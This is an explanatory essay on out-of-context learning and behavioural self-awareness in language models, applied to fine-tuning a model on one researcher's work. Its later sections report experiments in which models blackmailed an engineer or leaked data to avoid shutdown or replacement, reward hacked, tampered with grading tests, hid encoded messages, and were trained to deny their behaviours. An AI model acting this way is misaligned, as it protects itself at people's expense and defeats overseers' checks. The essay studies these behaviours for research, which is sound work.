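# Out-of-context learning of traits from descriptions, behavioral self-awareness, and what they imply for learning a researcher's outlook

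## What it means to learn a trait out of context

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text comes next. A developer can train a finished model further on any collection of writing, including everything that one researcher has published. If someone then asks the model about a problem the researcher never wrote about, it may use the researcher's turns of phrase but otherwise say what any chatbot would. Or it may weigh the problem much as the researcher would have, which would mean it had learned a way of judging that the researcher used throughout their work but perhaps never described. Research on *out-of-context learning* bears on which outcome to expect. In out-of-context learning, a model uses something it learned from training texts that are not in its prompt, without writing out any reasoning before it answers.

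People already build such models. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 further on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model, and asked 425 participants to tell Dennett's answer from four machine-written ones. Authors 39 (2026), a platform hosted at MIT, offers "AI researcher twins" trained on public papers, with a disclaimer that their replies do not reflect the real researchers' current views. The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026) describes how Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the stablecoin company Circle, trained an AI agent on his interviews, public writing and internal communications, then decided to let it talk to his more than 1,000 employees. There is also a scientific motive for building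 them. Ni, Dernoncourt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized Auto-Research* that AI systems that propose and run research mostly ignore who will use the output, although what counts as novel, valuable or feasible depends on the scientist.

In accounts like these, "trained" can mean that the system was trained further on the documents, or only that it can look them up when it answers.

### Weights, context and characters

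A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it turns the text so far into a probability for each possible next word. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the weights passage by passage, so that the word that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The result is a *base model*, which is good at continuing documents but is not yet an assistant.

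Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) note in *The Persona Selection Model* that to predict how a forum discussion continues, a model has to simulate the people in it, including their goals, writing styles and dispositions. They call such a simulated character a *persona*. In a chatbot, the persona that replies is "the Assistant", which developers shape in a later training phase by reinforcing good replies in sample dialogues. They think the Assistant's traits account for much of what a chatbot does, though they are unsure how complete that account is. On this account, training on a researcher's papers could make a model much better at predicting what that researcher would write without changing the Assistant.

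*Fine-tuning* is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. It adjusts the model's weights in the same way as pre-training. Because adjusting every weight takes a lot of compute, many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) traces the method to a hypothesis that the change a model needs in fine-tuning is far simpler than the model itself, so relatively few adjustable numbers can represent it. The same review cites evidence that LoRA keeps models closer to their pre-trained knowledge, whereas full fine-tuning fits the new data more tightly. Anyone training a model on one researcher's work would want some of both, because the model needs its earlier knowledge for problems the researcher never worked on, and a tight fit to the work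 might make its answers recognisably that researcher's.

The *context window* is the text a model can read while it produces an answer: the instructions, the question, any documents the user has pasted in, and whatever the model has written so far. Text in the window doesn't change the model's weights. You can therefore make a stand-in for a researcher either by pasting the researcher's papers into the window, or by fine-tuning the model on the papers and putting only the question in the window. The second method depends on out-of-context learning.

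### Reasoning that never appears in the window

Most of the literature uses the term out-of-context *reasoning*. Owain Evans (2026), in the short primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, applies it to cases where a model "reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning" and the reasoning is absent from the context window. In his example, a model is asked who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born, and is told to answer immediately, without thinking. It correctly replies "Camilo José Cela", which requires two facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won in 1989. A model that writes down both facts before answering is reasoning in context, because the year is already in the context window when it names Cela. When the model answers immediately, Evans presumes, it combines the two facts inside the forward pass, the single run of calculation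 that produces the next word.

The model may simply have memorised the answer. Evans concedes that researchers often cannot be sure, and that they look for questions whose answers are very unlikely to already be stated in the training data. The problem is worse with a well-known researcher, because the base model may have been trained on the person's papers, and other people's commentary on them, before any fine-tuning.

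Evans suggests that when a model trains on many examples that share a hidden pattern, part of the reasoning could be said to happen during training rather than when the model answers, as it compresses the data. A single rule that helps predict a thousand passages is more compact than a thousand separate memories. If a model does absorb a person's way of judging, this is a plausible way for it to happen.

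*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines out-of-context reasoning as the influence of a training document on a model's output when the document's link to the prompt is not obvious and takes a real understanding of both to see. Nearly everything a language model does meets this definition to some degree, as the paper notes, since a model always draws on information outside the prompt. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) defines the term as the ability to deduce implications by associating concepts, and argues that this one mechanism produces both impressive generalization and invented facts. The definition based on influence is more useful for traits, because a trait such as a habit of doubt shows in what a model does with a question and is not a conclusion from premises. For the same reason, the looser word "learning" suits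 traits better than "reasoning".

### Style, stated opinion and outlook

Suppose a researcher, R, has published papers and blog posts about language models for ten years. Many of the posts discuss new results, many of which rest on a single benchmark, a fixed set of test problems used to score models. R never accepts such a result without question. In one post, R asks whether the test problems leaked into the training data. In another, R reruns the comparison on a second benchmark. Often R says that it is too early to tell. R never writes down the rule "distrust a result that rests on one benchmark", but an attentive reader would soon infer it.

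R's *style* is how the posts sound, such as their clipped sentences and frequent openings with the number in dispute. R's *stated opinions* are the claims R has made, such as that a particular reasoning test is no longer useful. R's *outlook* is what R doubts, values and looks at first on any question. It is a set of *dispositions*, which are stable tendencies to choose or judge in a certain way across many situations. The distrust of single benchmarks is part of R's outlook.

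The differences are visible on a *held-out topic*, a subject absent from the fine-tuning texts. Suppose someone asks about a fertiliser that raised yields by 30% in a trial on one farm. A model that has learned only R's style will recommend the fertiliser in clipped sentences. R's stated opinions don't help, because none of them are about fertiliser. A model with R's outlook will ask what happened on a second farm, though its prose may sound nothing like R's.

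Many chatbots would ask about a second farm without any fine-tuning, so the test should compare the fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning. A model that had become skeptical of all evidence would also pass, so the questions should include a fertiliser that worked on six farms and that R would accept. R's posts may also fit more than one rule. If most of the single-benchmark results R discussed came from company announcements, "distrust companies" explains the posts about as well as "distrust single benchmarks", and a model could learn the wrong rule while reproducing R's style and opinions perfectly.

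Berglund and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can arrive at the same output, and all three could lead a model to doubt a lone result as R would. The prompt may instruct the model to be wary of such results. The question may nearly repeat one that R answered in a post, so that the model reproduces R's reply from memory. Or the model may express doubt even though the question shares no keywords with anything R wrote. Only the last case is evidence that R's outlook has carried over.

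Measurements on real people also show that models can capture a person's opinions better than their outlook. *HugAgent* (2025), a benchmark for simulating individuals, uses questionnaires and think-aloud interviews about healthcare, surveillance and zoning to test whether a model can infer what a person believes now and predict how those beliefs will change with circumstances. A Chinese news report on the study, 虎嗅网's *麻省理工等提出HugAgent* (2026), gives results for 54 participants. The best accuracy was 77.56% on current beliefs and 68.61% on new situations, while participants who answered again two weeks later gave the same answers 85.66% of the time. More interview material did not reliably help. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on new situations fell from 61.79% to 58.96% as the rounds of interview increased. On healthcare questions, GPT-4o was right about whether a person's belief would change only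 49.36% of the time, but when it predicted a change, it usually got the direction right (88.89%).

The results of that study suggest that even a full record of someone's opinions can leave much uncertain about how that person will judge something new. They don't predict how well a current model would do after fine-tuning on R, because the models in the study read the interviews in the context window, and the best of them on new situations, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old.

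### Four directions of learning

Experiments on out-of-context learning differ in their training data and in what they test for. Four combinations of training data and test matter for R, and success in one does not guarantee success in another.

A model can learn a behavior from a *description*, a text that says what someone or something does without showing an instance of it. Berglund and colleagues trained models on statements that a fictitious chatbot answers in German, then checked whether the models would answer in German when responding as that chatbot. For R, a description could be a colleague's profile of R containing the sentence "R never trusts one benchmark". A *demonstration* shows the behavior without naming it, as R's own posts almost always do. The two kinds of text can affect a model differently. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) first trained models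 on documents describing a fictitious character with two behaviors, then on question-and-answer pairs that showed one of the two. The documents alone changed little. After the pairs had brought out one behavior, the other emerged as well, although no pair had shown it.

In learning *from examples to an unstated fact*, the training texts are individual observations and the test asks for what they jointly imply. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) calls this inductive out-of-context reasoning. In one of its experiments, models named an unknown city after training only on its distances from other cities. A model trained on R's posts would show the same ability if someone asked what R thinks of single-benchmark results and it answered with a rule R follows but never wrote down. The model would then know something about R without necessarily sharing R's outlook, just as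 a biographer could know R's rule and still trust single-benchmark results.

In learning *from examples to a self-report*, a model trained on examples of a trait can then describe that trait in itself. Evans's example is a model that was trained on risky financial choices and afterwards described itself as "risk-loving", although the training data never mentioned risk. This ability is usually called *behavioral self-awareness*. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability of models to accurately describe or predict their own learned behaviors without being explicitly trained to do so. For R, the question changes from "What does R distrust?" to "What do you distrust?", and the model can answer correctly only if it has taken on the habit as well as the words for it. Bozoukov and colleagues also found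 that the self-awareness they induced was specific to its domain, with independent internal representations for different tasks. A model might therefore report its doubts about benchmarks accurately but not how it judges farm trials.

Finally, learning can spread *from narrow behavior to broad behavior*. Researchers train a model on one small habit and test whether its conduct changes elsewhere, without requiring it to describe anything. Marks and colleagues recount that models trained on writing insecure code expressed a desire to harm humans, and that training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states. Their explanation is that a person who does the one thing is more likely to do the other. This direction comes closest to the practical case, in which a model trained on posts about benchmarks should be able to make a judgment about fertiliser. It also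 carries a risk for anyone who wants a model to learn R's outlook in particular. If training on R's doubts moves the model toward the sort of person who doubts benchmarks, it may pick up other traits typical of such people, such as a contempt for industry labs that R does not share.

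## Acting out a behavior known only from its description

A model trained on a colleague's profile of R may be able to repeat "R never trusts one benchmark" when someone asks what R is like, but that would help little with a new problem. It would be more useful if the model expressed doubt when someone showed it a result from a single benchmark and asked how R would react. Berglund and colleagues tested this kind of ability in 2023, with behaviors much simpler than distrust and models that are now several generations old. Their scores are out of date, but later researchers have kept running into the difficulties they found.

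### Seven chatbots and no examples

Berglund and colleagues made up seven chatbots, each with one job. Pangolin answers in German and Albatross answers incorrectly. Raccoon replies to an adjective with its opposite, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. Kakapo picks out the name in a text, Narwhal judges whether a text is positive or negative, and Quokka responds to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The fine-tuning texts described these jobs but contained no examples of a chatbot doing them. At test time, the prompt gave the chatbot's name and a question, such as what the weather is like, and the model had to reply as that chatbot. Each chatbot got 100 questions, and the main score is the average accuracy across all seven.

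The first attempt failed. The researchers wrote one sentence about each chatbot, put 300 identical copies of each sentence into the fine-tuning set, and trained the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) for up to five passes over the data. The model scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in the automatic grading of one task.

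They then replaced the copies with paraphrases. They had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that no rewrite contained an example of the task. Accuracy rose to 17%.

Demonstrations of *other* chatbots helped further. The researchers described three extra chatbots and added 50 demonstrations of each, so that the model could learn that a chatbot's description predicts its replies. The seven test chatbots still had no demonstrations. GPT-3-175B averaged 37% with both paraphrases and these demonstrations, but without the paraphrases it did no better than before fine-tuning.

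The model's scores varied widely across tasks. It produced Quokka's fixed sentence every time and got about 70% of the antonyms and 60% of the calling codes, but only about 10% on names and on sentiment. Its scores for answering in German and for answering incorrectly rounded to zero. The zero for German is puzzling, because GPT-3 models answered most of Pangolin's questions in German in a harder experiment with a different prompt. The average across the seven tasks fell from 37% to 19% when the question appeared as a line of Python code.

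In the harder experiment, the prompt referred to Pangolin only by an alias such as "Latent's AI assistant". The model had to connect two sets of documents, one in which a company called Latent releases Pangolin and one in which Pangolin answers in German. LLaMA-13B had the best average, 9%, and outside the German task most scores were close to zero. A model asked about "the author of that critique", without R's name, would have to make the same kind of connection.

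With paraphrases and extra demonstrations, accuracy rose from 10% for the smallest of four GPT-3 models to 37% for the largest. Some of that improvement isn't due to out-of-context learning, since larger models also do these tasks better when the instruction is in the prompt.

A description can matter even if it rarely shows in a model's answers. In another experiment, the researchers trained LLaMA-7B to write film reviews as Pangolin, using reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a reward. A review earned up to 1 point for positive sentiment and a further 10 for being in German, though the prompt never mentioned German. After 500 steps, models that had trained on the descriptions of Pangolin replied in German 88% of the time, and their average reward reached 9.16. Models trained on the same data without those descriptions, which made up less than a tenth of it, never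 learned to earn the German bonus, and their average reward levelled off at about 0.95.

### Recalling is easier than acting

Berglund and colleagues also tested whether the models could state what each chatbot does, using 50 prompts that were absent from the training data. With enough data, the smallest models did this as well as the largest, but they improved much less at behaving as described. A small model could complete a sentence about Pangolin with the word "German" and still reply in English when acting as Pangolin.

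The two tests probably differ because a prompt about what Pangolin does resembles the training texts, which were sentences about Pangolin and its job, so the model only has to produce more text like them. A question about the weather gives it no such cue. The model has to recall the fact about Pangolin on its own and let it override a very strong expectation from pre-training, that an English question gets an English answer. This is conjecture, since the researchers measured the gap without looking inside the models.

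Paraphrases probably help for a related reason. A model can predict 300 copies of a sentence perfectly by memorising a string of words, without having to connect that string with anything else. When there are 300 different wordings, what they share is the fact, so storing the fact becomes the easier way to predict them. Word order also matters. In the same project, a model trained on a sentence naming Johann Xavier Smith as the mayor of Icardsville learned to go from his name to the office, but it did not become more likely to produce his name after a phrase about the mayor of Icardsville. A varied set of paraphrases will contain both orders. Berglund and colleagues left the questions of why paraphrasing helps and which kinds help most to later work.

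Someone who wants a model to act on a profile of R would therefore do better to find or write many accounts of R in different words than to copy the profile into the training set 300 times. The accounts would not have to make up most of the training set. In the experiments, accuracy fell only modestly when ordinary web text made up as much as 80% of it.

### When the texts disagree

R's colleagues might give conflicting accounts. Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can learn which source to rely on. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, that described each one differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also contained a description with no outlet attached, which matched one of the two. TechNews's reliability was the share of these 40 descriptions that matched its own. The researchers then tested which description the model followed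 for the other 20 chatbots, for which it had seen only the two conflicting reports.

| Reliability of TechNews | How often the model gave the TechNews version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The model had evidently learned which outlet was more reliable, and it relied on that outlet almost completely even when a quarter of the evidence contradicted it. But it only had to name each chatbot's task, not perform it, and the experiment's "demonstrations" were themselves descriptions. The researchers also tried to get models to *act* on the more reliable outlet's version, but the early results were inconclusive. So if R's posts match one colleague's account better than another's, a model might learn to repeat the better account without behaving any more like R.

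A description can also conflict with the demonstrations. R's profile might include an exception for medical trials, while every one of R's posts shows R doubting something. Meinke and Evans (2023) created such a conflict in *Tell, Don't Show*. They trained Llama-2 7B Chat on short exchanges in which the assistant refuses advice about body parts (an infected ear) and gives it about objects (a broken chair). Refusals always began with "Sorry" and advice with "Sure". In each run, they left four body parts and four objects out of the demonstrations and instead described, in 200 phrasings, how the assistant should respond to them. It should advise on two items from each group and refuse on the other two, so half of the descriptions went against the demonstrated pattern.

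To isolate what the descriptions did, they compared this model with one trained on the demonstrations alone:

$$\text{effect} = s\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{both}}(\text{Sure})}{p_{\text{both}}(\text{Sorry})} - \log\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(\text{Sure})}{p_{\text{demo}}(\text{Sorry})}\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{both}}$ is a probability from the model trained on demonstrations and descriptions, and $p_{\text{demo}}$ is one from the model trained on demonstrations only. The sign $s$ is +1 if the description recommended advice and −1 if it recommended refusal, so a positive result means the model shifted toward the recommended behavior. The result is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

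The effect averaged 0.58 nats over 20 runs, with a 95% interval of ±0.36. Meinke and Evans equate this with raising the chance of answering "Sure" from 1% to 3%. By the formula, the increase is smaller, since 0.58 nats multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which raises 1% to just under 2%. Either way, the model still refused almost every time, and Meinke and Evans acknowledge that the effect alone would have little practical consequence.

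They repeated the test on a task that suited models of many sizes. In short profiles of teachers, 80% from European countries were men and 80% from African countries were women, or the reverse. The descriptions gave certain held-out countries a gender ratio that broke this pattern. The descriptions shifted a GPT-3 model with 0.4 billion parameters by 0.31 nats and one with 175 billion by 0.52, a small gain for a model more than 400 times the size. Llama-2 7B shifted by 1.46 nats, more than the larger Llama-2 13B, which shifted by 0.99.

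Meinke and Evans tested whether the models had just associated a country's name with the word "female". They prompted with the capital city when the descriptions had mentioned only the country, and they wrote descriptions with "men" and "women" where the profiles used "Male" and "Female". The effects shrank but mostly remained, so the models had used some of the meaning of the descriptions, though the demonstrations still had more influence.

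Descriptions have much more influence when the examples fit more than one explanation. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats expressing those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. On subjects the chats never covered, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the chats showed these values less.

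R's posts have a similar problem, because they fit "distrust companies" about as well as "distrust single benchmarks". Documents explaining which of these R means might determine how the model interprets the posts, but would be much less likely to make it disregard them.

Li and colleagues got a similar result in a higher-stakes setting. In their tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company information. Training on both documents about the principles the model should follow and examples of it following them in simple conversations cut the rate of harmful conduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Neither the documents nor the examples alone reduced the rate nearly as much.

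### From one sentence to 40,000 documents

Li and colleagues used a method called *synthetic document fine-tuning*, in which developers train a model on many machine-written texts that treat a chosen claim or character as real. The method takes the lesson about paraphrase much further, because another model writes whole documents instead of rewording one sentence. The fact appears in them as it would in ordinary writing, as background, as evidence or in passing. Anthropic uses the method with documents about Claude's constitution, as one of several steps in aligning its models.

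*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adapts a pipeline by Wang and colleagues that generates many documents from a few facts. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given some trait in order to study it. The researchers begin with a "universe context", a description of a fictional world in which the claim is true, and derive 11 key facts from it. For each fact, a language model proposes 75 types of document. For each type it proposes 40 document ideas, and for each idea it writes between one and ten documents, briefly planning each one first. If every stage fills its quota, the pipeline produces 33,000 ideas and roughly 180,000 documents.

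The model then trains on these texts as it did in pre-training, by predicting the next word, rather than as conversations. Researchers often mix in ordinary text. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) combined about 56,000 generated documents, or about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), with an equal amount of standard pre-training text, and trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for one pass over the mixture using LoRA.

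Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) applied the method to traits in *AuditBench*. To test methods for detecting hidden behaviors, they trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictitious assistant, PRISM-4, with one of 14 such behaviors. Some are close to character traits. PRISM-4 may flatter every user, defer to users who are wrong, or care so much about animal welfare that it withholds information from people who might harm animals. Other behaviors depend on the situation. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, and another is skeptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation.

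For each behavior, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a story about researchers discovering it in PRISM-4, with about ten key facts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku turned these into 40,000 documents. Berglund and colleagues had less than 1/130 as many texts for each chatbot, and each was a sentence or so long. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their documents were enough to bring out the behavior when a prompt told the model to be PRISM-4. The test prompt gave the name and the maker but didn't mention the behavior, much as the earlier prompts had named Pangolin without mentioning German.

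To measure how strongly a model had acquired a behavior, they generated 50 scenarios meant to provoke it, had another model rate each response on a ten-point scale, and calculated the share that scored at least 5. All 56 finished models showed their behavior more than the original Llama did. But these scores can't be credited to descriptions alone, because half of the models had learned their behavior from example conversations. The other half had learned it from documents, but then went through a second round of training to make them deny the behavior, and that round included 1,000 conversations in which the assistant displayed it. The finding that documents are enough to teach a behavior applies to the models before this second round.

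Sheshadri and colleagues report in a summary of the work that, before the second round, models trained on documents confessed to their behavior on about 51% of the prompts meant to elicit a confession, compared with about 9% for models trained on examples. This fits the old gap between recalling and acting, since a model trained on examples has to find the words for a confession that a description would have provided.

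*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models treat facts implanted in this way as they treat their other beliefs, and found that they often do, but not always. The documents in *Shallow Beliefs* concerned *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task as intended. They presented reward hacking as compatible with being a well-behaved assistant because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. The hope was that a model with this belief could learn to exploit graders without becoming worse in other ways, but the documents failed to protect the model from broader misalignment.

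### Hard cases

None of these experiments shows a description teaching a model a skill it lacked. Berglund and colleagues concede that their tasks were all familiar to GPT-3, which had read plenty of German. It only had to learn from the descriptions when to use a skill it already had. Some of PRISM-4's behaviors are odder. One version hides messages about the welfare of AI systems in its output, encoded as numbers, but only when it believes it is generating training data. Another grows more and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. Llama had probably never come across an assistant that did either, but both behaviors combine familiar parts in unusual ways. Doubting a lone result is also familiar, so a description of R could plausibly lead a model to do it. But if R's judgment depended on a technique that R had invented, say for estimating how many test questions had leaked,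 a model might learn to name the technique and still apply it badly.

Denials are also difficult because they put R's name next to the trait they deny. A model that learned only which words go together would become more hostile after training on "R is not hostile to industry labs". *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work by Hu, Wright and colleagues, provides some indirect evidence on this. They wrote two sets of documents, one saying that Claude is prone to reward hacking and the other that it never reward hacks. Both sets use similar keywords at similar frequencies, and neither contains an example of the behavior.

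In the largest of the models they tested, the documents that affirmed the trait raised reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, and those that denied it lowered it to 3.5%. A separate model, Haiku, went from 4.1% to 7.2% or 2.9%. Word association can't explain why the two sets pushed in opposite directions. (The pattern was not universal. In one model the affirming documents produced no increase, and Hu and colleagues don't know why.)

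But the denying documents also made the largest model reason more often about earning reward in its private notes. The rate rose from 0.5% to 2.2%, compared with 7.3% for the affirming documents. The researchers suspect that this happened because some of the denying documents argue that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, which still brings up the subject of maximising reward. Those documents also gave Claude something to do instead, which was to follow the user's intent. A bare statement that R is not hostile to industry labs offers no such alternative, so a writer would do better to describe how R does treat them.

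Finally, the description may be of somebody else. Berglund and colleagues imagine Brad Pitt waking up with total amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He won't go looking for the medicine until it occurs to him that he may be Brad Pitt. In the experiments with Pangolin and PRISM-4, the prompt made this step unnecessary by specifying whose part the model should play.

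Even without such a prompt, a description of someone else can affect how a model behaves. In *Social Priors* (2026), descriptions of the people who use AI systems changed how much a model trusted and cooperated with others. Rewarding a behavior in one chatbot can also spread it to others. After reinforcement learning rewarded Pangolin for using German, two other chatbots that the same model could play, one described as French-speaking and one as Spanish-speaking, also used more German, though the increase was at most a tenth of Pangolin's.

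Such effects may not survive further training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that documents about misaligned AI systems made a model less aligned in situations resembling the documents, but that the change tended to disappear after further training in reasoning. The change also did not carry over to more realistic tests of the model as a chatbot and as an agent. Hu and colleagues likewise found that realistic later training removed the most harmful effects of their documents, such as tampering with the tests that graded the model's code, and weakened the rest. A model trained on profiles of R that answers in its own voice is closer to these cases than to Pangolin's, because nothing in the prompt tells it to be R.

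## Reciting a described character and having it

If a model trained on many profiles of R correctly answers that R distrusts results from a single benchmark, it can *recite* R's character. To *have* that character, it would also need to judge as R does on matters the profiles never mention, such as the fertiliser trial, and keep doing so when someone objects. Speaking German as Pangolin was an easier test, because the description named the behavior the researchers looked for.

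Slocum and colleagues proposed similar standards for facts. They call a model's belief deep if the model uses it in loosely related tasks, defends it when challenged, and represents it internally much like what it learned in pre-training. For example, a model that deeply believes the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven. A model can meet one standard and fail another. One model trained on documents claiming that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text that stated it.

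Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied tests like these to characters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B separately for each of 15 characters, using 300 questions and answers in the voice of a historical figure such as Darwin. The models answered questions about their identity in character 98% of the time. The researchers then had each model assert something false that its character would have believed, such as that light travels through an aether, and asked whether it was sure. The models stood by the claim only 14% of the time, even though the prompt still told them to be that person. A longer procedure, which started from a short written account of the character's voice and worldview and ended with training on self-descriptions in character, raised this to 62%. The two procedures differed in several ways, so the increase can't be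 attributed to the written account alone, and believing in the aether is different from having a way of judging. Still, the models' answers about their identity were poor evidence that they had taken on their characters' beliefs.

The same problem arises with traits. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, a June 2026 research update from Google DeepMind, describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a world in which Gemini has certain good traits. Early versions could name the traits when asked for, say, three important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. The team needed many more weeks of work to get the documents to change behavior as well.

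### What Claude thinks and what "you" think

Anthropic has tried to close this gap for Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) begins with email-agent tests like those of Li and colleagues, in which Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the models' safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats, had not prepared them for unfamiliar settings, where they fell back on what pre-training had taught them about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

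So they tried to change what the model expected of AI characters by training it on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well, and then on a generic set of chats. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and the constitution does not directly discuss scenarios like the one in the test, so the model could not have got this result by reciting what it had read. It extended the description to a new case, at least much of the time.

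The stories narrated the AI's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions. Adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misconduct by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories mattered, and suspect that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked. The characters may not need to be AIs. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), GPT-4.1 picked up a verbal quirk from human helpers in stories. It did so 49.6% of the time when the helpers came from elite universities and 21.7% of the time when they did not.

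Kutasov and colleagues also rewrote their documents as chats, in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the document's content. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution more accurately and made up less about it than models trained on the chats, though their advantage on open-ended questions was smaller. The researchers think this is because a model acquires most of its knowledge from documents and learns from chats mainly how to use it. A chat full of unfamiliar claims might teach the model that the assistant makes things up. If that's right, someone with a set of facts about R should write them up as articles rather than as answers to questions like "What does R distrust?"

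Kutasov and colleagues found that experimental models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, which they take as a sign that the models had partly internalised its content. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because larger and better sets of documents could improve memory and conduct separately, and early versions of Gemini remembered what they had been taught without acting on it.

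Their most relevant result for R is that, after training, the model answered "what does Claude think" differently from "what do you think". It had learned about a character called Claude without fully adopting that character as its own. The gap remained when the researchers added high-quality examples of the assistant answering in line with the constitution, and it was still present in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model. Anthropic had strong reasons to close it and far more data than anyone will have about R. A model trained on profiles of R has further to go, because the profiles are about somebody else. Asking "What would R think?" avoids the problem for someone who wants a forecast of R's opinion, but not for someone who wants an assistant that weighs evidence as R does without being told to.

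### Actions and reasons

Before turning to documents, Kutasov and colleagues tried demonstrations. They generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines a tempting opportunity to do something unethical, such as sabotaging a competing AI. Training on these transcripts barely helped, even though the scenarios closely resembled the tests.

They then generated the responses again with an added instruction that asked the assistant, for example, to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about its uncertainty. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but in the second set it more often explained its choice in terms of its ethics and values. These explanations were in the visible response, since the researchers had switched off the model's private reasoning. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's average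 rate of misconduct over three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Good conduct, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with reasons, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| Good conduct with reasons, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
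| The same kind of advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

The advice data looked much less like the tests, because the user faces the ethical problem and the assistant only talks it through. But nearly all of the benefit disappeared without the last step of preparing this data, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution more closely.

The safer conclusion is that well-reasoned responses taught the model much more than merely correct ones did. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the best instruction also told the assistant to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to humans, and the rewriting could have changed anything else about a response.

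A later experiment casts some doubt on even that. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught copies of gpt-oss-20b one of three constitutions containing the same five rules. One gave no reasons, one said that the rules bind the model because the constitution assigns them, and one derived the other rules from loyalty to America. The choice of constitution made little difference to the models' behavior, before or after further training.

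The two findings are compatible, I think, in the sense that they concern different kinds of reason.

In the third constitution, the rule against harm came with a justification, that America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI, whereas Kutasov and colleagues' best responses worked through a particular case. All three gpt-oss models also trained on example answers from a model that had been told to consider its constitution while reasoning, so none learned from conduct alone. Khursheed and colleagues trained only one model per constitution, so they could have missed a modest difference.

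This matters for R because R's writing explains some individual judgments but never states the general rule behind them. When R writes that a benchmark's problems were online for a year before the tested model was trained, so a high score may reflect memory, the post gives a reason for that judgment. When R writes only that it is too early to tell, the model learning from R gets a verdict without a reason. If the result about reasons carries over, training on a collection of verdicts, such as review scores and short replies, would change that model's judgment on new subjects only a little, even if every verdict is typical of R. Posts that argue a case through should change it more. Published papers may be a poor source of reasons, because they often leave out why the author chose one question and dropped another.

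The result may not carry over to R's particular doubts, because a model has no prior knowledge of them. Claude had already learned that blackmail is wrong, and the reasons may mainly have prompted it to apply that knowledge.

One could ask a model to supply R's missing reasons, but it would be guessing, because it would have nothing like the constitution Claude had to check its rewritten responses against. If it guessed that R distrusts companies, the fine-tuned model would learn that, even if the guess was wrong.

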